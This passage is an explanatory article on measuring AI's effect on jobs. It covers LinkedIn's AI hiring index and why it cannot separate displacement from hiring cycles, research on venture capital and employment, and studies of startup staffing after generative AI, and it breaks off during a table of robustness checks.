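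The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) estimated that 5,862 companies provided 86,139 AI jobs in 2024, up from 64,539 jobs at 3,713 companies in 2023 and 50,040 at 3,170 in 2022. The series now extends to 2025, so these are not the latest estimates. The researchers identified companies from websites, news, business databases and official records. They counted every employee at "dedicated" AI companies, whose main revenue comes from AI. For "diversified" companies, which sell AI alongside other things, they estimated the number of AI staff from web data. They left out firms that only use AI made by others, so this count also excludes the bank's machine-learning engineer.

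The increase of 21,600 AI jobs in 2024 can include existing jobs at companies newly added to the study. The number of companies rose by 58 per cent and the number of jobs by 33 per cent, so the average company had 14.7 AI workers in 2024, down from 17.4 the year before. The additions included 165 large firms, among them the London Stock Exchange Group. These firms came into scope partly because they had begun to offer AI services and partly because they now mention AI more often when describing their products. Any of the group's staff who already worked on AI were added to the 2024 total without changing jobs. The researchers tightened their criteria that year because so many companies were adding AI to their marketing.

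Unlike the best-known international measure of AI hiring, the study's figures are at least numbers of jobs, so anyone can add them up and compare them with total employment.

### The OECD.AI hiring index

OECD.AI's relative AI hiring index uses LinkedIn data to compare the yearly growth of AI hiring with that of all hiring in the same country. LinkedIn measures overall hiring as the share of members who added a new employer to their profile in the same period as the job began, and AI hiring as the same share among members who count as AI talent. OECD.AI's method note describes the index as a ratio, so 1.0 means equal growth and 1.2 means that growth in AI hiring outpaced growth in all hiring by 20 per cent. Bertamini and colleagues, in a 2026 paper on AI indices, treat it as a difference, subtracting growth in all hiring from growth in AI hiring. For small changes, the two forms give nearly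 the same answer.

An invented country with 1,000 AI hires and 100,000 hires in total last year shows how little the index reveals about jobs.

| This year | AI hires | All hires | Growth in AI hiring | Growth in all hiring | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hiring grows | 1,050 | 100,000 | +5% | 0% | +5 |
| All hiring falls | 1,000 | 95,000 | 0% | −5% | +5 |
| Both fall | 900 | 85,000 | −10% | −15% | +5 |

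The index is plus 5 in every row. In the first row, AI employers hired 50 more people than the year before. In the second, they hired no more than the year before, and 5,000 fewer people found new jobs in the country as a whole. In the third, AI hiring fell by a tenth.

The second and third rows are plausible. LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026) put worldwide hiring at 20 per cent below its pre-pandemic level, which the company attributed to economic uncertainty and changes in monetary policy rather than AI. In the European Union, hiring in January 2026 was 26 per cent below January 2019 and 15 per cent below January 2025, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn data shows EU hiring at 26% below 2019*. If AI hiring had stayed level over that last year, the fall in overall hiring alone would have put the index at about plus 15.

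Even a rise that came entirely from AI hiring would not show that the number of AI jobs had grown, because some hires replace people who have left.

### One equation with three unknowns

Slower employment growth in countries and years with a high index could mean that AI was replacing workers. The usual way to check is a regression, which finds the straight line that best fits the data. Its slope, the coefficient, measures how much employment growth tends to differ when the index is one unit higher. Bertamini and colleagues prove that this coefficient mixes the effect of interest with two other things, and that the three cannot be separated without more data.

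Write *H* for growth in all hiring, *h* for growth in AI hiring, and *R* for the index, so that *R* = *h* − *H*. AI hiring partly follows the general market and partly goes its own way, so they split it in two:

*h* = γ*H* + *u*

Here γ (gamma) measures how strongly AI hiring moves with all hiring. If γ is 0.5, a 10 per cent fall in all hiring comes with a 5 per cent fall in AI hiring. The remainder, *u*, is the movement specific to AI. Substituting this into the definition of the index gives:

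*R* = (γ − 1)*H* + *u*

They then write employment growth, *g*, as the effect of AI-specific hiring plus everything else:

*g* = δ*u* + η

The number researchers want is δ (delta), which is negative if AI-specific hiring reduces employment. Everything else that moves employment, including recessions, is in η (eta). With β for the regression coefficient, Var for how much a quantity varies and Cov for how far two quantities move together, the algebra gives:

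β × Var(*R*) = (γ − 1) × Cov(*H*, *g*) + δ × Var(*u*) + Cov(*u*, η)

The first term on the right is relative cyclicality. Suppose a recession cuts all hiring by 10 per cent and AI hiring by 5 per cent. The index rises by 5 while employment falls, even though AI has not replaced any workers. The second term contains the effect researchers want to measure. The third is the common shock, which is anything that affects both AI-specific hiring and employment without either causing the other. For instance, a rise in payroll taxes might lead firms to hire AI specialists and cut other staff.

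Researchers can calculate the left-hand side from published data. On the right, γ, δ and the common shock are all unknown, so a single equation has to determine three numbers. Suppose the left-hand side is −0.5. Each of these invented cases fits it exactly:

| Case | Relative cyclicality | Effect sought | Common shock | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hiring falls less than other hiring in recessions | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
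| AI hiring reduces employment | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| AI hiring raises employment, but a tax rise hides it | 0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Adding countries or years to the data doesn't help. The standard technique of comparing each country only with its own average and with other countries in the same year doesn't help either. It removes permanent national differences and Europe-wide shocks, but each adjustment adds both a new equation and a new unknown, the common shock that remains afterward.

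The sign of the cyclicality term can't be determined from theory either. Specialists are expensive to find and train, so firms may keep hiring them through a downturn, which would put γ below 1 and make the coefficient negative even if AI displaced nobody. But in 2022 and 2023, specialist hiring in Europe fell further than hiring in general, which suggests a γ above 1. An instrument would solve the problem if it shifted AI-specific hiring without affecting total hiring or anything else in η. Bertamini and colleagues found none in the published data. The most likely candidates, venture capital and the migration of skilled workers, both tend to rise when the economy is strong.

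### What publishing total hiring would fix

One remedy is for LinkedIn to publish the underlying numbers, which it already has. If researchers knew *H*, they could add it to the index to recover *h*, measure γ directly and calculate *u*. They could then compare employment growth with *u* while holding total hiring constant, which would remove the cyclicality term exactly. In the table above, the new coefficient would be zero in the first case and −0.5 in the other two, so researchers would know that recessions did not explain the result in those two. They still could not tell a harmful effect of AI hiring from a helpful one hidden by a tax rise, because the common shock would remain.

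Partial disclosure can make an estimate worse. If relative cyclicality pushes the coefficient down and a common shock pushes it up by the same amount, the two errors cancel, and removing only one leaves the other. In a simulation with a true effect of zero, Bertamini and colleagues found that the index alone gave coefficients between −0.35 and +0.07, depending on the strength of the common shock. After disclosure, the range narrowed to between −0.18 and +0.18, but for some shock strengths the estimate was further from zero than before.

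The provider would have to publish counts, since LinkedIn's hiring rates also depend on how fast its membership is growing. Smoothing in the published index would leave some error. Even complete disclosure would not yield AI's total effect on employment, because δ measures only the effect of AI-specific hiring with total hiring held fixed. If a firm adopts AI and stops recruiting junior staff, the lost jobs appear as lower total hiring, which the calculation holds constant.

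Counts can help explain why a share changed. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots, the share of comparisons that included one of Anthropic's Claude models fell from 34.6 to 16.4 per cent between June and August 2024. Bertamini and colleagues used the site's published records to check whether Claude had lost popularity or quality. The total number of comparisons per day had stayed flat, and 14 newly added models accounted for 57 per cent of the later comparisons. Claude's win rate against the same opponents, with its own mix of models held fixed, had barely changed. Nobody outside LinkedIn can run a similar check on the hiring index.

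### What the European data show

Bertamini and colleagues ran the regression anyway, to see how much the data could support. They matched the index with employment figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, for 24 to 27 European countries, depending on the test. The main regression covers 24 countries from 2019 to 2024 (144 country-years) and controls for permanent differences between countries, Europe-wide changes, skills migration, the share of graduates and AI policy.

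When a country's index was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, its employment growth was about 0.47 percentage points lower. In a country with 10 million workers, that is about 47,000 fewer jobs added in a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.97 points lower to 0.02 points higher, so it only just includes zero. Controlling for GDP growth and unemployment hardly changed the estimate, but this doesn't rule out relative cyclicality, because neither variable measures total hiring.

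The result depends largely on two or three countries. Estonia supplies 61 per cent of the information behind the estimate in one calculation, and Türkiye supplies 47 per cent in another. Estonia and Latvia have the two most extreme values of the index, both in 2019 and more than four standard deviations above average. Small countries make relatively few AI hires, so their growth rates swing widely. Dropping Türkiye moves the estimate from −0.47 to −0.35, while dropping Estonia moves it to −0.73.

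To allow for this, Bertamini and colleagues calculate an effective number of countries, which is 1 divided by the sum of each country's squared share of the information. It would be 24 if all 24 countries contributed equally and 1 if one country contributed everything. Here it is 2.3 in the main calculation and 5.5 with a different weighting. The smallest effect that such a study can detect four times out of five is its standard error, 0.24 points, multiplied by a factor that grows as the effective number falls.

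| Effective number of countries | Approximate factor | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (all contribute equally) | 2.9 | 0.70 points |
| 5.5 | 3.6 | 0.86 points |
| 2.3 | 8.9 | 2.13 points |

The last two figures are 1.8 and 4.5 times the estimate of 0.47. This comparison partly repeats the finding that the estimate is uncertain, since the figures and the estimate come from the same regression. Past automation is a more independent benchmark. Even 0.70 points a year is larger than any employment effect that researchers have documented for earlier waves of automation, so an effect of a historically normal size would probably have gone undetected.

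The association also disappears in newer data when 2021 is excluded. A second sample, covering 26 countries from 2021 to 2025 with a more recent version of the index, shows lower employment growth where the index is higher, but the association is weaker than in the older sample. In 2021, the EU redesigned its Labour Force Survey, which interrupted the employment series, and that year's growth is measured against the pandemic slump of 2020. When Bertamini and colleagues leave out 2021, the coefficient moves from −0.027 per index point to +0.002, which is effectively zero. In the older sample, dropping 2021 leaves the estimate almost unchanged at −0.45.

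Part of the disagreement may come from the index itself. Its two versions both cover 208 country-years, but the correlation between them is only 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match in movement. The older version is positive in 200 of the 208 cases and the newer one in 119, so in at least 81 cases the older version shows AI hiring outpacing other hiring and the newer one does not. Bertamini and colleagues found no public notice explaining the revision.

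A related LinkedIn measure, "talent concentration", avoids the problem of total hiring because it divides the number of AI workers by the number of LinkedIn members. Yearly changes in it had almost no association with employment growth (+0.02 points per standard deviation, p = 0.91). If there were no association, a result at least this far from zero would occur 91 per cent of the time. The test had a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original 0.47, so it is better evidence than the tests that were too weak to find anything, but it can't exclude a smaller effect.

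Comparisons of occupations within countries are equally inconclusive. Employment in occupations with high AI exposure, meaning that AI could do or assist much of their work, grew relatively more slowly in countries and years with a high index. But only two of the six versions of this test were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and only one was under a stricter procedure. Removing 14 extreme observations, mostly from 2021, out of 1,458 roughly halved the main estimate. Employment in the most exposed third of occupations still grew faster than in the rest, both before generative AI and in 2023–2025.

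### Does venture capital predict the index or employment?

Bertamini and colleagues also tested whether AI investment comes before hiring. Countries whose investors put more venture capital into AI in one year tended to have a higher AI hiring index the next, with a coefficient of 3.60 (p = 0.048). The association appears only after adjusting for national differences and Europe-wide changes. Without those adjustments, it is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A higher index could also reflect faster AI hiring, slower hiring of everyone else, or both.

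The more direct test found no statistically significant relationship between an industry's AI venture capital and its employment growth a year later (coefficient −0.388, p = 0.299). This is weak evidence against job creation because the industry data assign each investment to the investor's country, and the company that receives the money may hire elsewhere. A startup's hiring may also take longer than a year, or be too small to show up in the employment of a whole industry.

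They also tried an instrument that combined each country's mix of industries with the growth of AI venture capital in those industries elsewhere in Europe. The instrument needed a stable link with AI hiring to work, but the link was positive in the simplest calculation and negative once they added controls, so they drew no conclusion about cause and effect from it.

### What the indices can still show

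The hiring index is more useful for dating changes than for explaining them. In the newer version, the median across 27 European countries was between 1.5 and 3.4 from 2018 to 2020, negative from 2021 to 2023, then 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025. AI hiring began to outpace other hiring again in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some of the rise was a recovery to the earlier level, and AI hiring may not have been growing. If all hiring in a country fell by 15 per cent in a year, as LinkedIn's figures show for the EU in the year to January 2026, an index of 8 would mean that AI hiring had fallen by about 7 per cent.

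Indices can also show that two things rise and fall together, as venture capital and the hiring index did, and how concentrated an activity is. Data on shares can show employment moving between industries. Across 33 countries, Bertamini and colleagues found that between 2018 and 2025 the share of workers rose by 0.96 percentage points in IT infrastructure and hosting and by 0.90 points in health care and drugs, while it fell by 1.48 points in their catch-all category for other industries. Total employment could have grown, shrunk or stayed the same while these shares changed.

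## Did venture capital create jobs before the AI boom?

Economists have tested for decades whether venture capital raises employment, mostly using data on US firms, cities and counties from the 1980s to about 2020. Most of the evidence points to more jobs where the money goes, but the size of the effect depends greatly on whether researchers measure venture capital by the number of companies funded or the dollars invested.

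### A few firms with many employees

Supporters of the venture capital industry, including the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, often point out that venture-backed firms are rare but employ many people. ITIF's *How SBA's Affiliation Rules for Venture-Backed Firms Will Limit the Effectiveness of the Paycheck Protection Program* (2020) cited a finding that venture-backed firms added workers eight times as fast as other firms between 2006 and 2008. Its later report, *Venture Capital and Advanced Technologies Drive US Employment*, found that venture-backed firms made up 0.2 per cent of US firms between 2018 and 2022 but accounted for 12.5 per cent of employment.

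Those two percentages come from a working paper, *Technifying Ventures*, by Ando, Dinlersoz and colleagues (2025). They linked a US Census Bureau survey of businesses to employment records for nearly every US employer and to PitchBook's data on funding rounds. A firm counts as venture-backed if it has ever raised venture capital, so Google's entire current workforce would count, even though Google raised its venture money in the 1990s.

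ITIF's percentages cover only firms that are at least 11 years old. When younger firms are included, venture-backed firms make up 0.64 per cent of all firms and 13.26 per cent of employment. So most venture-backed firms are ten years old or younger, but they employ only about 0.7 per cent of workers. Nearly all the jobs in the headline figure are at companies that raised their first money long ago and survived. If AI startups follow the same pattern, those that raised money in 2025 will not employ a noticeable share of the workforce for years.

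ITIF also misread one of the paper's statistics. Ando and colleagues divide each group's share of employment by its share of firms and call the result an odds ratio. For older venture-backed firms that use advanced technology such as AI or robotics, they report 12,677. ITIF took this to mean that the group's share of employment was "more than 12,000 times greater" than its share of firms. But the ratio is a percentage, so 12,677 means about 127 times. ITIF's own figures confirm this, since 8.6 per cent of employment divided by 0.07 per cent of firms is about 123. The number is hard to check in the paper because the formula printed beside it uses the wrong employment share and would give about 61,900.

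| Firms aged 11 or more | Share of all firms | Share of employment | Ratio | Average employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture-backed, advanced technology | 0.07% | 8.63% | 127 | 2,944 |
| Venture-backed, other | 0.12% | 3.96% | 32 | 737 |
| Not venture-backed, advanced technology | 5.97% | 26.72% | 4.5 | 104 |
| Not venture-backed, other | 45.66% | 42.13% | 0.9 | 21 |

The ratio is another way of stating size. The average US firm has about 23 employees, and 2,944 divided by 23 is about 128. The table shows that venture-backed firms that last are very large, but not how large they would have become with a bank loan instead.

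### A model without venture capital

To estimate what venture capital adds to the whole economy, Ando and colleagues built a mathematical model of startups and removed venture capital from it. In the model, a founder chooses between advanced and conventional technology, then gets money from either a bank or a venture capitalist. Venture capitalists also advise the firm, which makes it more productive on average, but they charge for their effort, so only the more promising startups find them worth the fee. Removing venture capital from the model lowers GDP by 4.4 per cent. ITIF puts the fall in employment at 3 per cent, though the paper shows that result only as a bar in a chart.

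Venture-backed firms employ 13.26 per cent of workers, and a 3 per cent fall is less than a quarter of that. So even in a model that gives venture capital an important role, more than three-quarters of those jobs would exist without it, at other firms or at the same firms with other finance. The model also has no unemployment; people choose to work less because wages fall when venture capital disappears.

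The 3 per cent estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how firms grow. In the model, the productivity of firms with advanced technology rises 3.7-fold between the startup years and maturity if they have venture backing, but only 1.4-fold if they have bank finance. Ando and colleagues chose these factors so that the model would match the actual employment of mature firms. Removing venture capital therefore also removes the faster growth, even though some of the real companies might have grown quickly under any investor. The model allows for investors initially choosing better startups, but it attributes the later difference in growth to the source of finance. The estimate is probably at the upper end of the range for this kind of model.

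### Comparing funded firms with similar unfunded ones

Part of the gap in employment between venture-backed firms and others may come from selection. In the 2018 Census survey, venture-backed firms with advanced technology had 172 per cent more employees than firms of the same age, industry and state that had neither venture funding nor advanced technology. The gap fell to 89 per cent once Ando and colleagues also controlled for traits such as the owner's education and experience, whether the firm had patents and whether it aimed to grow. These differences therefore accounted for roughly half of the gap. Selection may also explain some of the rest, because surveys cannot record everything that investors notice about a founder.

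Matching goes further by comparing each funded firm with the most similar unfunded one. Ando and colleagues looked among unfunded firms of the same age, industry, size group and technology use for the one with the most similar employment over the previous five years and the most similar estimated chance of getting venture capital. Over the ten years after funding, venture-backed firms had on average 42 to 49 per cent more employees than their matches, depending on the method. By the tenth year the gap was 73 to 104 per cent. The average effect was 13 to 20 per cent larger for firms that used advanced technology.

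Ando and colleagues call these results "suggestive" of cause and effect. A venture capitalist may have backed one twin because it had just signed a large customer, which its employment history would not show. The comparison also uses the logarithm of employment, which is undefined for a firm with no employees, so firms that close appear to drop out. Because the twins are in the same industry, they may compete, and any jobs the funded firm takes from its twin would then count twice.

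*On the Life Cycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms* (Puri and Zarutskie, 2012) used 25 years of data to compare venture-backed firms with similar firms that had no venture funding. It included firms that failed, which matters for counting jobs. Venture-backed firms grew larger than their matches whether they eventually succeeded or failed. Fewer of them failed overall, mainly because fewer failed in the first years after funding. They were no more profitable than their matches when they were sold, listed on the stock market or closed. Venture capital therefore seems to fund growth before profit, and jobs at a company that is not yet profitable last only while investors keep funding them.

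Ando (2025), in *Dynamics of High‐Growth Young Firms and the Role of Venture Capitalists*, likewise found that employment and payroll grew faster at venture-backed firms, which also needed large investments at the start. Other research suggests that a large part of what investors do is pick good companies. Samila and Sorenson, whose study of US cities is described below, cite an estimate that the choice of companies explains roughly two-thirds of the difference between venture capital firms in how often their companies go public. They also cite a German study in which funded companies had more patents than the average startup when they received the money, but were no more innovative afterwards than similar companies.

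Matched studies count only jobs at the firms they compare, so they miss the jobs that funded firms take from rivals and the jobs at new companies started by funded firms' former employees. Researchers therefore also look at total employment in places where venture capital is available.

### More venture capital in a city

Samila and Sorenson studied all 329 US metropolitan areas from 1993 to 2002. They measured venture capital in three ways: how many companies local investors funded for the first time, how many investments they made in total, and how many dollars they invested. They counted each investment in the investor's metropolitan area, even if the company was elsewhere, because their instrument predicts which investors have money to invest.

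They compared each area with itself over time, after accounting for national changes, the area's own growth trend, population and patents. They also found that next year's funding was unrelated to this year's employment, whereas the two would be related if investors were simply following growth.

Samila and Sorenson used the returns on college endowments as their instrument. Endowments try to keep a fixed share of their wealth in each kind of asset, and they prefer local funds. In the data, an investor was about twice as likely to back a fund in its own area as one in an adjacent area. Samila and Sorenson therefore expected a good year for endowments nationally to bring more venture capital to areas near many experienced institutional investors. To avoid counting institutions that had joined a local boom, they included only those that had been investing in venture capital for at least ten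 years.

| What doubles | Rise in the area's employment |
|---|---|
| Companies funded for the first time | 0.22% to 1.24% |
| All investments | 0.13% to 0.57% |
| Total dollars invested | 0.00% to 0.09% |

*Range across Samila and Sorenson's methods.*

The 1.24 per cent estimate comes from the instrument. It is the largest estimate but is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.3 to +2.8 per cent. The instrument gives firmer evidence that venture capital increased the number of new businesses and total pay. The estimates without the instrument are more precise, but a third factor that both attracted investors and raised employment could more easily bias them.

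In the average area, investors funded about four new companies a year, so doubling that number means funding four more. Using the 0.22 per cent estimate, Samila and Sorenson calculate that one more funded company was associated with about 148 more full-time-equivalent jobs in the area. It was also associated with about two additional new businesses, or about seven using the instrument, both more than the one company funded.

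They offer two explanations. First, many founders start a company before they look for investors. The median company in their data got its first venture money 1.6 years after it opened, so a better chance of funding may encourage people to start companies even if they never receive any. Second, employees of funded startups may learn how to run one and leave to start their own, or inspire others to try. Some of the 148 jobs must have been at existing employers, because two new businesses would need more than 70 employees each to account for them all, far more than such firms usually have.

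Funding an additional company appears to have raised employment much more than giving the same money to companies that already had funding. In the two methods that follow areas over time, doubling the money invested raised employment by no more than 0.02 per cent, or one or two jobs per extra $1 million in an average area. The average area received about $9.5 million for each newly funded company, so 148 jobs per company is about 16 per $1 million.

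### Counties with friends among investors

A more recent paper, *The Impact of Venture Capital on Economic Growth* (Poelhekke and Wache, 2023), finds a much larger effect of dollars invested, using data on 3,132 US counties from 1986 to 2019. It counts each investment in the county where the company was, which matters because only 10 per cent of the money stayed in the investor's own county and 39 per cent in the investor's own state.

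Their instrument relies on founders usually reaching venture capitalists through people they know. Facebook publishes an index of how likely two people in different counties are to be friends on its site. For each county, Poelhekke and Wache measured the venture capital supplied by investors in every other county, giving more weight to counties with which it shared more friendships. They left out any investment in the county's own metropolitan area so that a local boom could not drive the result. When investors in San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, have more to invest, a county with many friends there should receive more venture capital than a county with few.

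One study estimates that doubling venture capital raises a county's employment and total pay by 7.0 per cent the following year, and its number of workplaces by 7.5 per cent. That works out to about 40 jobs and $7 million in pay for each $1 million invested. The result holds without California, Massachusetts and New York, the three main sources of venture capital.

The estimate is valid only if friendships with investors affect local jobs solely through venture capital. Poelhekke and Wache adjust for each county's connections to places with a large GDP to account for ordinary trade. But they can't rule out that a technology boom also leads large companies to open offices in counties where their staff have friends and relatives. The Facebook friendship index is from August 2020, after the period they studied, so some of the friendships may have resulted from earlier investment, though they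 cite evidence that the index is stable over time.

The estimate of 40 jobs per $1 million seems too high for two reasons. First, pay of $7 million for 40 jobs is $175,000 per job, which is hard to believe for an average that should include shop and restaurant workers. Some of the extra pay may have gone to people who already had jobs. Second, the study's data put US venture investment at about $45 billion in 2019, when the NVCA counted more than $100 billion. If the data also miss more than half of the money in other years, the same number of jobs would be fewer than 20 per $1 million.

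### Local industries that shrink

An area's total employment can rise while some of its industries lose jobs. Kwon and Sorenson (2021), in *The Silicon Valley Syndrome*, looked for such losses in US metropolitan areas from 2003 to 2012. They divided each area's economy into industries that sell to other regions and attract venture capital, such as software; other industries that sell to other regions, including most manufacturing; and local services, such as restaurants and dentists. They followed each group for five years after venture capital arrived, and checked the results with another instrument for the supply of capital.

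Employment rose in the industries that attract venture capital and in local services. In the other industries that sell to customers elsewhere, the numbers of businesses and workers fell.

Kwon and Sorenson compare this to the "Dutch disease", named after the decline of manufacturing in the Netherlands when gas exports pushed up the value of the country's currency. Cities in one country share a currency, but a local technology boom still raises wages, rents and house prices. A restaurant can charge more because its competitors nearby face the same costs, but a factory competes with factories in cheaper places and may have to shrink or close. Kwon and Sorenson note that a San Francisco house-price index roughly quadrupled in thirty years. A limited supply of housing probably made the problem worse there than it would be in most cities.

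Total employment in an area can rise while some of its industries shrink, so these losses are consistent with the gains that Samila and Sorenson found. Kwon and Sorenson also found more jobs in two of their three groups. The shift between industries still matters to workers, because a machinist who loses a job cannot easily become a software engineer, and the new local-service jobs may pay less. Average income fell among low-paid service workers such as waiters and bartenders but rose among doctors and dentists.

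Local losses may overstate the national loss. If a factory closes because rents rise in Seattle, a competitor in Ohio may take over its orders and hire some workers. Local gains can overstate national ones for the same reason. Neither study measures these shifts between areas, so neither gives a national total.

### Applying the county estimate to AI

The rate of 40 jobs per $1 million seems far too high for AI investment. Stanford put private investment in US AI companies at $285.9 billion in 2025, which at that rate would mean about 11.4 million jobs. US employment grew by 885,000 in the year to October 2026, so the estimate could be right only if employment would have fallen by more than 10 million without AI investment. PitchBook-NVCA's narrower figure of $209.0 billion still gives 8.4 million jobs, and Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026 would account for 2.6 million.

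The rate fails partly because Poelhekke and Wache estimated the effect of doubling venture capital, not of adding a fixed sum. Counties that received any venture capital in a year got $63.2 million on average. At that average, 40 jobs per $1 million equals about 7 per cent of employment in a county with about 36,000 jobs. If the same county already received a hundred times as much, doubling the money would still add 7 per cent, so each extra $1 million would add a hundredth as many jobs.

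| Venture capital already arriving each year | Extra money if it doubles | Jobs added at 7% | Jobs per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $63 million | $63 million | 2,520 | 40 |
| $630 million | $630 million | 2,520 | 4 |
| $6.3 billion | $6.3 billion | 2,520 | 0.4 |

*An invented county with 36,000 jobs.*

Samila and Sorenson also conclude that each additional dollar of venture capital has a smaller effect than the one before. Even the percentage should not be applied to the whole country, because a county can grow quickly by attracting workers from other counties, while the country as a whole has far fewer people to draw on. The increase from $45 billion in 2019 to $285.9 billion is about 2.7 doublings, which at 7 per cent each would have raised national employment by about 20 per cent.

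The largest AI companies also spend a smaller share of their money on people. The AI lab in the earlier invented example pays directly for about 0.4 job-years per $1 million, or just under one if its suppliers' technicians and builders are included. To reach 40, its spending would have to create dozens of jobs elsewhere for every one it pays for. Small startups in many counties come closer, because they spend most of their money on people.

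Finally, the instrument measures the effect on companies whose chance of funding depended on whether the founder's community had friends among investors. OpenAI doesn't depend on such connections. An investor may decide whether a small-city founder's company exists, while another $10 billion for a leading lab mostly changes how much computing it can buy. On the earlier evidence, the number of companies that get their first funding is probably a better guide to new jobs than the total venture capital raised, which in the first quarter of 2026 included $188 billion for four companies worldwide.

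## Do startups still add staff as AI funding grows?

Most of the evidence on venture capital and jobs comes from years when startups spent much of the money they raised on hiring. Generative AI may have weakened the link between funding and hiring, because startups can now pay for AI to do some of the work they would once have hired people to do. US startups still hire more people than they lose, but they add far fewer than in the funding boom of 2021, even though investors are putting in more money. AI is probably only part of the reason.

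### Existing startups after ChatGPT

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out. They linked company and funding records from Crunchbase and PitchBook to employment histories from Revelio Labs, which collects online profiles, so their headcounts miss people without one. The average startup had 11 employees and the median had six. Most had never raised venture capital.

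They gave each startup a score for its exposure to generative AI:

*E* = Σ (*s* × *e*)

Here *s* is the share of the startup's staff in an occupation, *e* is the share of that occupation's tasks that generative AI could do, and Σ means adding up over all the startup's occupations. In an invented example, a startup has six programmers, with an *e* of 0.6, and four salespeople, with an *e* of 0.2. Its exposure is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.44. Gupta and colleagues used each startup's staff from September to November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, so later hiring and firing could not change its exposure.

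The comparison is a form of difference-in-differences that uses startups' scores instead of dividing them into two groups. It tests whether employment changed more from mid-2021 to mid-2025 at startups with higher scores. It compares each startup with itself over time and with others in the same industry and state in the same quarter, adjusting for founding year, size and earlier growth.

After ChatGPT's release, employment at a fully exposed startup (a score of 1) fell by nearly 8 per cent relative to a startup with no exposure. Few startups are close to either extreme, and 80 per cent score between 0.25 and 0.50. Gupta and colleagues give the average score as 31 per cent in their text but 39 per cent in their summary table. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the average startup's loss is about 2.4 per cent with the first figure and 3 per cent with the second, which is about a third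 of a job in a company of 11 people.

Even that small loss is relative, so a startup that would have grown from 10 people to 12 might instead have grown to 11.6. When Gupta and colleagues simply compared the more exposed half of startups with the less exposed half, the difference was only 0.6 per cent and barely distinguishable from zero.

The employment gap came from more people leaving. At a fully exposed startup, the share of staff who left each quarter rose by about one-fourth, from a base of 5.75 per cent, while the hiring rate hardly changed. Those who left were mostly junior staff and people in hands-on roles such as coding and analysis, and the share of managers and other senior employees in the workforce rose. People who left were more likely than before to go six months or longer without a new job, or to move to jobs that probably paid less, but no more likely to start companies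 of their own.

Startups whose founders had computer science degrees cut staff the most, by about 19 per cent at full exposure, compared with 5 per cent for other startups. Whether a startup had raised venture capital before ChatGPT's release made no clear difference.

More exposed startups also seem to have produced more. Their contributions to code on GitHub, where programmers share and track their work, rose by 64 per cent at full exposure, or about 21 per cent at an exposure of 0.39. This estimate is imprecise. It uses only the fifth of startups that Gupta and colleagues could match to GitHub, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7 per cent to a rise of about 190 per cent. AI may also have made it easier to produce code that adds little value. The sales data, which cover just under half of the startups, give firmer evidence. A fully exposed startup's chance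 of being in the top fifth by sales rose by 4.4 percentage points, from 17.7 per cent.

Gupta and colleagues found that the chance of raising a further round of venture capital rose by 21 per cent at full exposure, from 7.9 to about 9.6 per cent. However, Impink and Wright found in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools?* that software startups using generative AI to develop products raised 15 per cent less than similar startups, though early adopters that aimed at broad markets raised 30 per cent more. Both results could be right, because Gupta and colleagues measured potential use of AI and Impink and Wright measured actual use, but together they make it doubtful that using AI reliably helps a startup raise money.

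### Jobs at startups founded later

A study that follows companies founded by 2021 can't count jobs at companies founded in 2023. In a hypothetical city with 100 startups of 11 employees each, AI reduces those startups' employment by 3 per cent, or 33 jobs. AI also makes it cheaper to start a company, so seven extra startups open with five people each, adding 35 jobs. The city's startups employ two more people than before, but a researcher who followed only the original 100 would report a loss of 33 jobs.

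Gupta and colleagues therefore also studied investors and new companies. They compared venture capital firms that had mostly invested in exposed industries and states with those that had not. After ChatGPT's release, the exposed investors made about 7 per cent more first investments in new companies, but each investment was about 12 per cent smaller, so the total they invested hardly changed. Gupta and colleagues suggest that lower labour costs made it cheaper to try an idea, so the same fund could back more ideas.

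They then grouped startups into 8,665 markets, each a combination of industry and state. In the more exposed markets, founders started about 6 per cent more companies than in the less exposed ones, and the average startup became about 4 per cent smaller. Total startup employment was 0.5 per cent lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 per cent to a rise of 0.9 per cent, so a modest net loss is possible.

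Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found that after generative AI tools became widely available, about 20 per cent more firms opened in industries with above-median exposure to AI than in those below the median. They measured exposure by how often people used Anthropic's Claude for each kind of task. In a separate sample of startups from Crunchbase, new companies in exposed fields had about one employee fewer than the average of 4.6.

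Bena and colleagues use employment data from the US Census Bureau, which do not depend on people updating a profile. In exposed industries, employment at firms less than two years old rose by 7.4 per cent relative to other industries, while employment at older firms did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that new companies can offset losses elsewhere. That conclusion is uncertain because very young firms employ few people. If they employed 3 workers in every 100, a 7.4 per cent rise would add about 0.2 jobs per 100 workers, and a 0.23 per cent fall at older firms would cancel that gain.

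Both studies estimate what happened to startups once AI tools became available, including startups that never raised money, so neither measures the effect of AI funding. Bena and colleagues found that the increase in new firms was larger outside the three main venture capital states. Some of the new jobs may therefore be due more to cheap AI tools than to investors. Both studies also leave out jobs that the startups' customers cut after buying their software.

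### AI or the end of cheap money?

When ChatGPT came out, the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March 2022 and venture funding was falling. If startups with many jobs exposed to AI also relied most on cheap money, Gupta and colleagues could have mistaken the effect of a funding shock for an effect of AI. They repeated the main test in several ways to check.

| Version of the test | Fall in employment at full exposure |
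|---|---|
| Main result | 7.5% |
| Without startups that had raised venture capital before ChatGPT | 8.0% |
| Without California and New York | 8.0% |
| Without technology industries | 6.9% |
| Without startups that mention generative AI in their descriptions | 5.7% |
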